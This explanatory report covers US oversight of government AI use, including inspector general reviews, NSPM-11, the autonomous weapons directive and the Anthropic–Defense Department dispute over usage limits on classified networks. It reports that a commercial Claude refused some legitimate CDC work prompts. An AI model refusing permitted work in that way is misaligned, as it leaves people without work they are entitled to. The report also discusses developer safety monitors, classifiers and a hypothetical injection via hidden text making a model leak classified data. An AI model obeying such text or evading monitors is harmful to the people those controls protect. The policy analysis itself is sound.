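| Update policies to cover AI | Review technology policies and revise them where needed | December 31, 2026 |
| Continually update the inventory | Add an AI checklist to every technology purchase | June 30, 2026 |
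| Assess risks and authorization before allowing AI on the network | Create a process for reviewing systems that introduce AI | December 31, 2026 |

The purchasing checklist should catch new contracts, but it could miss an employee using a free chatbot in a web browser. The last plan may help with AI features that a vendor adds to software the department already owns. None of the recommendations requires the department to suspend the 73 uses until someone authorizes them. USDA OIG accepted the plans, and the department must send proof of completion to its own chief financial officer.

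### What the inspectors could not see

Both reviews were inspections, which require less evidence and documentation than audits under professional standards. VA OIG interviewed leaders and read policies, messages and minutes. The only prompts it described were those employees had chosen to share, and people tend to share prompts that work well. It did not report examining a sample of actual conversations or comparing AI-written notes with what happened in the appointments.

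The law would have entitled the inspectors to any conversations the department kept, but they would have had trouble matching those conversations to patients' records. Nothing in a record identifies the notes that AI helped write, and a clinician might have edited the draft before saving it. Labeling the notes when clinicians create them would make a later investigation much easier, and VA OIG cited the lack of such labels as a safety problem.

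Neither office reported testing how a model behaved, so the reviews do not show how often VA GPT invents a symptom or whether a software update has changed its accuracy. The tools also changed while the inspectors worked. Neither chat tool could search the web during the VA OIG review, but the department had enabled web search in Copilot Chat by the time the final report appeared.

Undeclared use was hardest to find. USDA OIG started from the department's list, so its figure of 73 out of 82 excludes any tools that employees had left off. Inspectors could look for those tools by examining network traffic or interviewing ordinary employees, but this would take more time and technical skill than checking whether each listed use had an authorization.

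AI may help inspectors do more of this work. The VA OIG team used Copilot Chat, with prompts that colleagues had evaluated, to review interview transcripts and other evidence, then checked the results against the originals. VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) also describes tools that transcribe and summarize interviews. The team said its own use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for its decisions. The department defended its clinicians' use of AI in a similar way, although the inspectors described how they had checked the output.

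### Fewer staff and fewer reports

Early in his second term, President Trump removed 18 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires, according to the Congressional Research Service. A report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee puts the number at 19. The difference may come from the Treasury Department, where the White House sent a removal email to an official who was not the inspector general, as Lawfare reported.

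Trump told reporters that "some people thought that some were unfair or some were not doing their job". Several of the former inspectors general sued. A court agreed that the removals were improper but did not order reinstatement at the preliminary stage, because the President could give the required notice and remove them again. The notice rule can delay a removal and force the President to explain it, but it cannot keep an inspector general in office. Some critics want Congress to allow removal only for specific causes, such as misconduct. Opponents reply that this could protect inspectors general who perform poorly.

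Many of the posts have stayed vacant through 2025 and 2026, leaving acting officials in charge. Acting inspectors general have the same legal powers, and many are career staff, but someone hoping for the permanent job may be reluctant to criticize the agency. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that some offices now have political appointees in management positions, which breaks with past practice. In September 2025, the White House budget office withheld money from the council that coordinates inspectors general. The council's public library of reports and several inspectors general's websites went offline, and the budget office did not release money until November.

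In *Oversight diminished* (2026), the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, tried to measure the effect on the offices' work. It compared the number of reports that inspectors general at Cabinet departments issued between October 2025 and March 2026 with the 2020–2024 average. The average office issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports. By May 31, 2026, it also had 19 percent fewer staff than in December 2024. The offices at Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development had lost the most staff and had the largest drops in investigative reports, from 54 to 59 percent.

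The staffing figures are stronger evidence than the report counts. A 43-day shutdown fell within the six months that the Partnership examined, and the Partnership does not appear to have adjusted its comparison of report counts for this. It also acknowledges that counting reports gives a review of one hospital the same weight as a review of a whole department. In August 2026, it revised its audit figures for Veterans Affairs after feedback on how best to count audits. The shutdown cannot explain, however, why the offices had about a fifth fewer staff the following May.

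Other figures are more favorable to the inspectors general. Congress has declined, on average, to cut their funding since fiscal year 2024, despite requests from the administration. Together they identified nearly $66 billion in potential savings in fiscal year 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Strengthening Accountability* (2026). But that fiscal year ended before the six months that the Partnership studied, and savings are a poor measure of work on AI safety. VA OIG's summary of its chatbot review, for example, lists the money it identified as $0.

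### When an agency head can stop a review

The Defense Department has five inspectors general under these statutes, one for the whole department and one each for four of its intelligence agencies. The CIA has its own, and another covers the whole intelligence community. An agency head may not block a review, but the U.S. Code makes important exceptions for the Defense Department and, in separate provisions, for the CIA. The U.S. Code (2021) has a similar provision for the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies.

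| Who can stop a review | Legal test | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense | Necessary to preserve national security interests | A statement from the inspector general within 30 days, then the Secretary's reasons within another 30 |
| CIA Director | Necessary to protect vital national security interests | The Director's reasons within seven days, classified as appropriate |
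| Director of National Intelligence | Necessary to protect vital national security interests | A submission from the Director within seven days |

The Secretary of Defense can stop a review by the department-wide inspector general only if it requires certain kinds of information, including sensitive operational plans, intelligence, and other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general works under the Secretary's direction on such reviews even if the Secretary does not stop them. This authority would probably cover a review of a model that helps plan military operations, but not a review of how staff write routine memos with GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot portal.

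The U.S. Code lets the Treasury Secretary stop certain sensitive reviews. Its section *Special provisions concerning the Department of Justice* gives the Attorney General control over reviews that need sensitive information about intelligence matters.

There is a reasonable case for these powers, because an investigation gives more people access to secrets and gathers them in one place, which could endanger a current operation or a source. The duty to notify Congress also makes it harder to stop a review in secret. But the committees learn only that an official stopped a review and why, so they would have to investigate for themselves to learn what the inspectors might have found.

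Even without such an order, the public may learn little. The CIA inspector general's half-yearly report is classified and goes first to the Director, who has 30 days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In the report, the inspector general must certify that the office had full access to the information it needed. The inspector general must also tell the committees immediately if the office cannot get important documents any other way. But the law does not expressly require the inspector general to publish individual reviews, so a CIA counterpart to the Veterans Affairs report might never reach anyone outside the agency and those committees.

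## The 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security

Presidents set separate AI rules for national security systems, the government computer systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. President Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

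NSPM-11 applies to the "national security enterprise", which includes the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems. The term also includes any agency that serves "a national security role", a phrase that could cover much of the government.

### From a list of uses to four pillars

NSM-25 both promoted and restricted AI. AGORA's summary, *National Security Memorandum on AI*, lists strengthening national security through AI among its aims, along with safety and hiring. The main restrictions were in an accompanying framework. It prohibited certain uses, identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum risk-management practices, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). An official planning a new use could check it against those categories,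 much as a civilian official does with the budget office's definition of high-impact AI.

NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". In their place it has four general policies, or pillars:

1. Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay".
2. Adaptation: agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers. They may build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
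3. Assurance: AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. No company may be able to disable a system that personnel depend on.
4. Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations.

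| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A list of specific uses | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | A category with extra scrutiny | No such category |
| Minimum safeguards | Risk management practices for agencies to follow | General duties to test and control AI, with details left to later documents |
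| Rights | Human rights, civil rights, civil liberties and privacy | Civil liberties, the Constitution, and laws protecting the privacy of American citizens |

An auditor can fairly easily compare a use with a specific prohibition, but a ban on unlawful surveillance mostly repeats existing law. To apply that ban, the auditor must first work out what the law allows, and the agency's lawyers may have answered that question in a classified opinion.

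NSPM-11 defines a system as controllable if the agency can "monitor the operation and outcomes" and correct them. This definition could help auditors, because an agency that takes it seriously will probably keep logs, which an inspector general could request. But NSPM-11 does not specify what agencies must record or how long they must keep those records.

The accountability pillar makes it harder for an officer to blame the software, but it includes no penalty and gives no outside body a role in enforcement. The White House fact sheet describes a chain of command that runs from the American people through the President to the warfighter. On that view, voters are the final check on how the military uses AI, but they cannot judge uses that remain secret.

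Inside the Department of Defense, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer oversees the responsible use of AI, while the military services and defense agencies carry out the policy. In October 2026, GAO reported staffing problems and poor collaboration in this arrangement. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions as of February. The chief AI officer has also moved down the hierarchy, reporting since August 2025 to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

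Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. Use cases and agents are different, but personnel had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by that spring, so the list probably gives overseers only a rough idea of how personnel use AI. GAO recommended that the department address its staffing needs and define roles in the forum where officials discuss responsible AI. It also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

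### What NSPM-11 demands of AI companies

Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether the condition about knowledge and approval applies only to modifications, but the White House fact sheet also applies it to disabling and degrading a system. The rule followed a contract dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic.

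When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can change it or switch it off. A contract can forbid this, but an agency can prevent it only by running the model on computers outside the developer's control. NSPM-11 lets agencies use "contractual clauses or other means", although a contract alone hardly satisfies a rule about what the developer is able to do.

The rule makes good military sense because a unit that has tested a model for planning supply convoys needs the same model to be available during the operation. Stable versions could also help investigators, who could repeat an old query on the model the agency used if the agency had kept a copy.

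The approval requirement could delay a fix when a developer finds a fault. For example, a developer might discover that text hidden in a captured document can make the model reveal classified information. The developer would need government approval before making a material change to the military's copy, but NSPM-11 does not define a material change or set a deadline for the government's answer.

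The rule also leaves open whether developers may restrict how agencies use a model. The Secretary of Defense had taken a position on this in a new AI strategy issued in January 2026. GAO reported that, under the strategy, responsible AI means using models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications.

If a company has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars, agency heads must end its contracts, including its work as a subcontractor, as far as the law permits. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence make the decision for their own categories of system, and other agency heads make it for theirs. The law firm Crowell & Moring highlighted the clause to its clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) and predicted that the pillars would probably become contract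 requirements.

The word "repeatedly" suggests that a single refusal to change a contract would not be enough. But NSPM-11 does not define a pattern or require the agency to hear the company's side first. Because the test refers to all four pillars, an agency could in principle use it against a company that helped with unlawful surveillance or one that insisted on keeping an off switch.

Agency heads may set up a process for granting waivers of up to one year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence. NSPM-11 calls for "enhanced oversight" of these waivers but does not name an overseer.

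### Who receives the reports

NSPM-11 sends most of its reports to officials in the White House.

| Decision or document | Who must receive it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver for a company that would otherwise lose its contract | The President's science and technology adviser and national security adviser | Within 30 days of the waiver |
| Joint strategy on AI risk management and assurance | Those two advisers, the OMB director and the National Cyber Director | By about October 3, 2026, for review before publication |
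| Standard testing methods | The science and technology adviser and the National Cyber Director | By about October 3, 2026, for review before any publication |
| Decision to end a company's contract | No recipient named | No deadline |

An agency head must report a waiver personally and in writing, which makes it difficult to blame a subordinate for the decision. The two advisers can also compare waivers across agencies, which an inspector general in a single agency would struggle to do. But both advisers work for the President, and NSPM-11 does not require anyone to publish even a summary, whereas the budget office's M-25-21 requires civilian agencies to publish one when they waive a safeguard.

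NSPM-11 does not mention inspectors general or require any report to Congress. It cannot cancel the legal powers of inspectors general, and other laws still require agencies to make some reports to Congress. But a committee may have to ask which excluded companies still supply an intelligence agency, and it would have to suspect that some do before it knew to ask.

In October 2026, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He also leads a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Clayton now both leads White House AI policy and decides on exclusions and waivers for intelligence systems. Concentrating these responsibilities in one official may speed up decisions, but it leaves less separation between the people who make a policy and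 those who apply it.

Like M-25-21, NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Someone who suspected unlawful surveillance, or a company that lost its contract, would have to rely on the Constitution or another law.

### The governance policy, the annex and the testing methods

The most important missing piece is a governance policy for AI in national security systems. NSPM-11 directed the OMB director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security standards for these systems, to produce one by about September 3, 2026. The policy must contain "implementation and reporting requirements" and follow civilian rules such as M-25-21 as closely as possible, "to the extent appropriate".

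Such a policy could restore much of the Biden-era framework, including a high-impact category and minimum safeguards, but the phrase "to the extent appropriate" would also permit a much weaker version. By early December, three months after the deadline, neither OMB nor the committee appeared to have published a policy.

The committee could enforce parts of a policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) lets it direct an agency head to take any lawful action to protect a national security system from an information security threat. If a model was leaking classified files, for example, the committee could tell the agency to disconnect it. This power would be of little use against a secure model that wrongly identified people as terrorists.

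NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" by about September 3. Within another month, the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense, working through the head of the National Security Agency, had to propose standard ways to test AI and verify that it meets requirements. It is unclear whether either document has been completed. The President could have issued the annex on time without the public knowing, and agencies could be using the testing methods in classified form.

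Standard methods would help inspectors general with the right clearances, because checking whether an agency followed the government's own method takes much less expertise than designing a new test for a frontier model.

Agencies must bring their existing policies into line with NSPM-11 after the new guidance appears, so many older internal policies probably remain in use. But because NSPM-11 rescinded the earlier guidance immediately, outsiders cannot easily tell which safeguards an intelligence agency still follows.

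### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including remotely operated armed vehicles, and is meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures.

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, as Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, explained to the trade publication Breaking Defense. It also requires senior officials to review certain weapons but does not prohibit any particular weapon. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

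In June 2026, a department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive is less strict than that, since its review process is for weapons that can attack targets without troops intervening, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes. An officer who launches such a weapon decides when and where to use it, but may not approve each target.

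Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. A spokesperson said in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo it. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that officials had granted waivers. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop which weapons had been reviewed.

NSPM-11 ordered the Secretary of Defense to update the directive by about September 3, 2026, and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, says this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. Frequent review makes sense because the technology changes so quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a new policy could be out of date within six months.

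The department does not appear to have published the update by early December, but it has continued to expand its use of autonomous weapons. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programs together. A November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin initial operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The project's leaders plan to consult Congress about new powers by the end of 2026. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, they wrote, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

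Whether the directive's review covers a frontier model depends largely on what counts as a weapon. A chatbot that ranks possible targets for an officer does not fire anything, so it could fall outside the review even if the officer accepts nearly all of its suggestions. NOTUS reports that Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, and that the directive has no specific testing rules for this kind of AI.

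One proposal would treat the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. CSIS points out that this would require a new definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favors updating the definitions. A wider definition would subject more software to senior review but could delay tools that only sort information.

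Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked Hegseth in June what the department was considering for the update, and had received no answer when NOTUS published its article. Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the central role of human judgment into law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a defense bill on June 10 that would do some of this. The bill would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the bill does not define. It would also require the department to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee also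 largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI.

### Delay and dependence on one supplier

The administration argues that earlier presidents slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and let the government become dangerously dependent on single vendors. It says that rival countries, meanwhile, deployed military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. In NSPM-11, the administration promises to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. This goal is reasonable, since intelligence analysts should have models at work that are at least as good as the ones they can use at home.

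NSPM-11 addresses dependence on one vendor. By about October 3, the defense and intelligence agencies had to revise their purchasing processes to quickly bring in advanced models from several companies. They also had to start exchanging data and models with one another. With several suppliers, an agency can keep working if one has an outage, raises its prices or withdraws. The order to end contracts undermines this goal, because each exclusion leaves the government with fewer suppliers. Waivers can reduce the effect for a year at a time.

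The administration offers less evidence that the old rules caused delay. In its fact sheet, the White House blames NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" but gives no example of a system that the memorandum delayed. It also celebrates agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their technology on the department's classified networks. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 the following month. Officials may have disregarded the old rules or moved more slowly because of them, but the rules did not prevent a large deployment with several suppliers.

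### The privacy group's objection

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to rights while giving agencies little idea of how to protect them. EPIC also claims that most of the memorandum works against protecting rights. That goes too far, because much of the text deals with computing power, hiring, training and security, which agencies can pursue without violating rights.

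EPIC is right that NSPM-11 contains no equivalent of the earlier framework. When EPIC published its criticism on June 9, the administration could have replied that the governance policy would supply one within three months. That reply became much weaker after the deadline passed without a published policy.

EPIC also objects to NSPM-11's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the Constitution and privacy laws protect many noncitizens too. NSPM-11 does not remove those protections, since it separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution and must operate within existing law. But agencies could copy the narrower wording into their own policies. An analyst following such a policy might check whether an AI search was permissible for a citizen but skip that check for a permanent resident, who would probably never find out.

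## Frontier models on classified military networks

The Department of Defense runs frontier models on classified networks, where the public, and often the developers, cannot see how it uses them. Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models there. In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's Claude models after the company refused to let the military use them for every lawful purpose.

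### Impact Levels and GenAI.mil

The department gives cloud computing services an Impact Level, which determines how sensitive the information on them can be. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified information. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Level 7 covers the most highly classified systems, though Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls the term "semi-official".

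GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot portal, operates at Level 5, so staff can use it for sensitive information but not classified information. For almost nine months it offered only Google's Gemini. xAI's Grok and a military version of ChatGPT joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department had also planned to add Claude, until its dispute with Anthropic. It intends to extend the portal to Levels 6 and 7, according to one of its AI officials (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*).

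Some staff find the government's tools much worse than the ones they can buy themselves. One official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### How Claude reached the classified networks

The best public description of how frontier models reach classified military networks comes from a lawsuit. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic supplied the military. The company first needed a top secret facility clearance, which lets a business support classified projects. The department's counterintelligence agency granted the clearance after 18 months of vetting.

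Anthropic also built separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. Commercial models can refuse requests that are part of a government employee's job. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The Department of Defense has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov ran on classified networks inside Maven, Palantir's military software system.

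The department and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

After the department approves a model, the military's copy does not change, and Anthropic cannot update it or shut it down. To improve the model, the company must train a new one, which the department then tests and approves. This arrangement was already close to what NSPM-11 later required of every supplier.

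### What Anthropic could observe

The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and makes customers agree to a usage policy.

Claude Gov's protections are weaker. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block an answer, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Claude Gov's usage policy also allows more activities, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy for the department always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. But the California court found these bans were "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see what the department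 did with Claude.

If an analyst used Claude Gov to sort millions of Americans' messages by political opinion, the monitor might give the prompts a high score, but Anthropic would not know. If the department or its contractors kept the scores, an inspector general with the right clearance could still use them, but would have to know to ask for them.

Most of the evidence on these points came from Anthropic executives, who had reason to show that the company could not interfere with military systems. The government did not rebut it, although it had justified its actions against Anthropic partly by claiming that the company could disable Claude during an operation.

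Developers can still learn indirectly about how their models are used. Before the dispute reached a crisis, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation in a conversation with one of the department's software suppliers. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company had no objection to that use. A developer that depends on such conversations will hear about some uses by chance and miss most of the others.

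### From "any lawful use" to the President's order

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department wanted the company to remove all its usage limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) that extended the demand to all of the department's contracts for AI services. He gave the head of acquisition 180 days, until about July 8, to add "any lawful use" language to them. The language lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's normal policy prohibits it.

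The strategy also required the department to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not reliably do what people intend. He set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He also listed testing among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. The department's own tests matter more when a developer cannot monitor its model in use, so shorter testing could remove some of the remaining protection.

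Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had been exchanging emails and draft contract language since December. The California court described their private negotiations as consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one. Both sides were also making their case in public.

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to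 declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

That week the department offered terms that included some of Anthropic's proposed language on surveillance and autonomy, a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), Anthropic thought the department could still set the restrictions aside when it thought this necessary. On February 26, Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

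At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic sued. The California court ruled against the government in August, but a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a separate case in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

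### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's post. It published part of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it also rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

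Much of the published wording ties these limits to rules that already bind the department. For example, the contract bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says later changes to laws and policies cannot loosen the contract, because it refers to them as they stood when it was signed. But the sentence about human control gives no date for the rules it refers to, although a separate sentence about testing cites the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date.

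On March 2, OpenAI and the department added stronger language on surveillance, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including through personal data bought from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

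OpenAI relies on more than the contract. It says it has kept these safeguards:

- The model runs only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer.
- OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers, which are programs that flag prohibited requests, and can update it.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government.
- OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks it.

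OpenAI says this setup lets it "independently verify" that the department respects the limits, which would give it a much better view than Anthropic had. Outsiders cannot test that claim because the system is classified. A classifier might also miss illegal surveillance, because a request to summarize a thousand messages looks much the same whether the government obtained them lawfully or not. Cleared staff could ask where the messages came from, but the published terms do not specify whether they would get an answer or could take their concerns to an inspector general or Congress.

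The cloud-only rule makes it harder to put the model inside a weapon that must work without a connection. But Bloomberg pointed out that cloud networks can also run automated decision-making systems, although people can control these systems or cut them off more easily. A cloud model could therefore choose targets for a connected weapon unless the contract or the safety software prevented it.

OpenAI's control over its safety software may also conflict with NSPM-11, which later barred suppliers from being able to disable or degrade a system. A classifier that blocks a request during an operation might do that. It is unclear whether the department has asked OpenAI to change the arrangement.

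Google accepted looser terms in April. Its contract allows "all lawful use" of Gemini on classified networks, a source confirmed to Axios. The news site The Information reported that the contract requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request and gives the company no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Reuters could not verify the report. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the contract's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

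| Term | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Not where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
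| Safety software | Scores prompts but cannot intervene | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Google adjusts it at the government's request |

Anthropic's limits on weapons were the strictest, but OpenAI has more ways to detect a breach if its safeguards work as it describes. The wording attributed to Google's contract is weak on both weapons limits and breach detection, since "should not" is more an expectation than a prohibition.

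### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, the department announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks for "lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia. Oracle joined a few hours later.

The announcement did not say when the models would arrive or how much, if anything, the department was paying. It mentioned tasks such as combining data and supporting commanders' decisions, but gave no specific uses. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies had signed contracts, while others were still settling the details. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* could not establish whether all eight had full authorization for the classified networks.

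Michael said the department had learned that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He wanted a mix of proprietary models, open-source models and cloud providers. Open-source models make the department less dependent on developers because the department can run its own copies. Developers also have even less opportunity to observe or restrict how the military uses these models.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, called the agreements necessary and "long overdue". She said much military work is filling in forms and formatting talking points, which the models could speed up. With several models, staff can also compare answers and learn that the models make different mistakes. But Kahn said the department still needed to train users to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

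Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Claude by September 10. He expected to finish by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier, and he said its users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had an interest in describing the change as a success. Still, the speed of the move shows that one company can do little to stop a use of AI by refusing to support it when other companies are willing to.

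### Whether developers should act as a check

The government's main argument is that the right to decide belongs to elected officials. In his February 27 post, Hegseth said that the President and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a President but not the head of Anthropic. If one company could forbid autonomous weapons, the same principle would let another forbid the defense of an ally its owner dislikes.

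Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, made a more practical argument after the California ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael told the court that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, which a commander facing a missile attack would not have time to do.

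That is a good argument against giving a company a role during operations, but it is less convincing against limits that both sides know in advance. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei publicly accepted that the department makes military decisions. The department had also worked under the two limits for about two years. If it later found them unacceptable, it could buy another model, as it eventually did.

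Anthropic has a different argument for each limit. On surveillance, it told the department that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". Reading millions of people's messages once took more analysts than any agency could spare, so the law did not need to forbid it. An "any lawful use" clause permits whatever the law does not forbid, including uses that only AI has made practical. The weakness of this argument is that closing such gaps is normally Congress's job, and a company that does it by contract binds only its own customers.

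On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer knows how it trained a model and where it has failed in other settings. But the department, unlike Anthropic, tests Claude on military tasks and sees the results in the field, so neither has all the evidence. The company's case should weaken as models improve.

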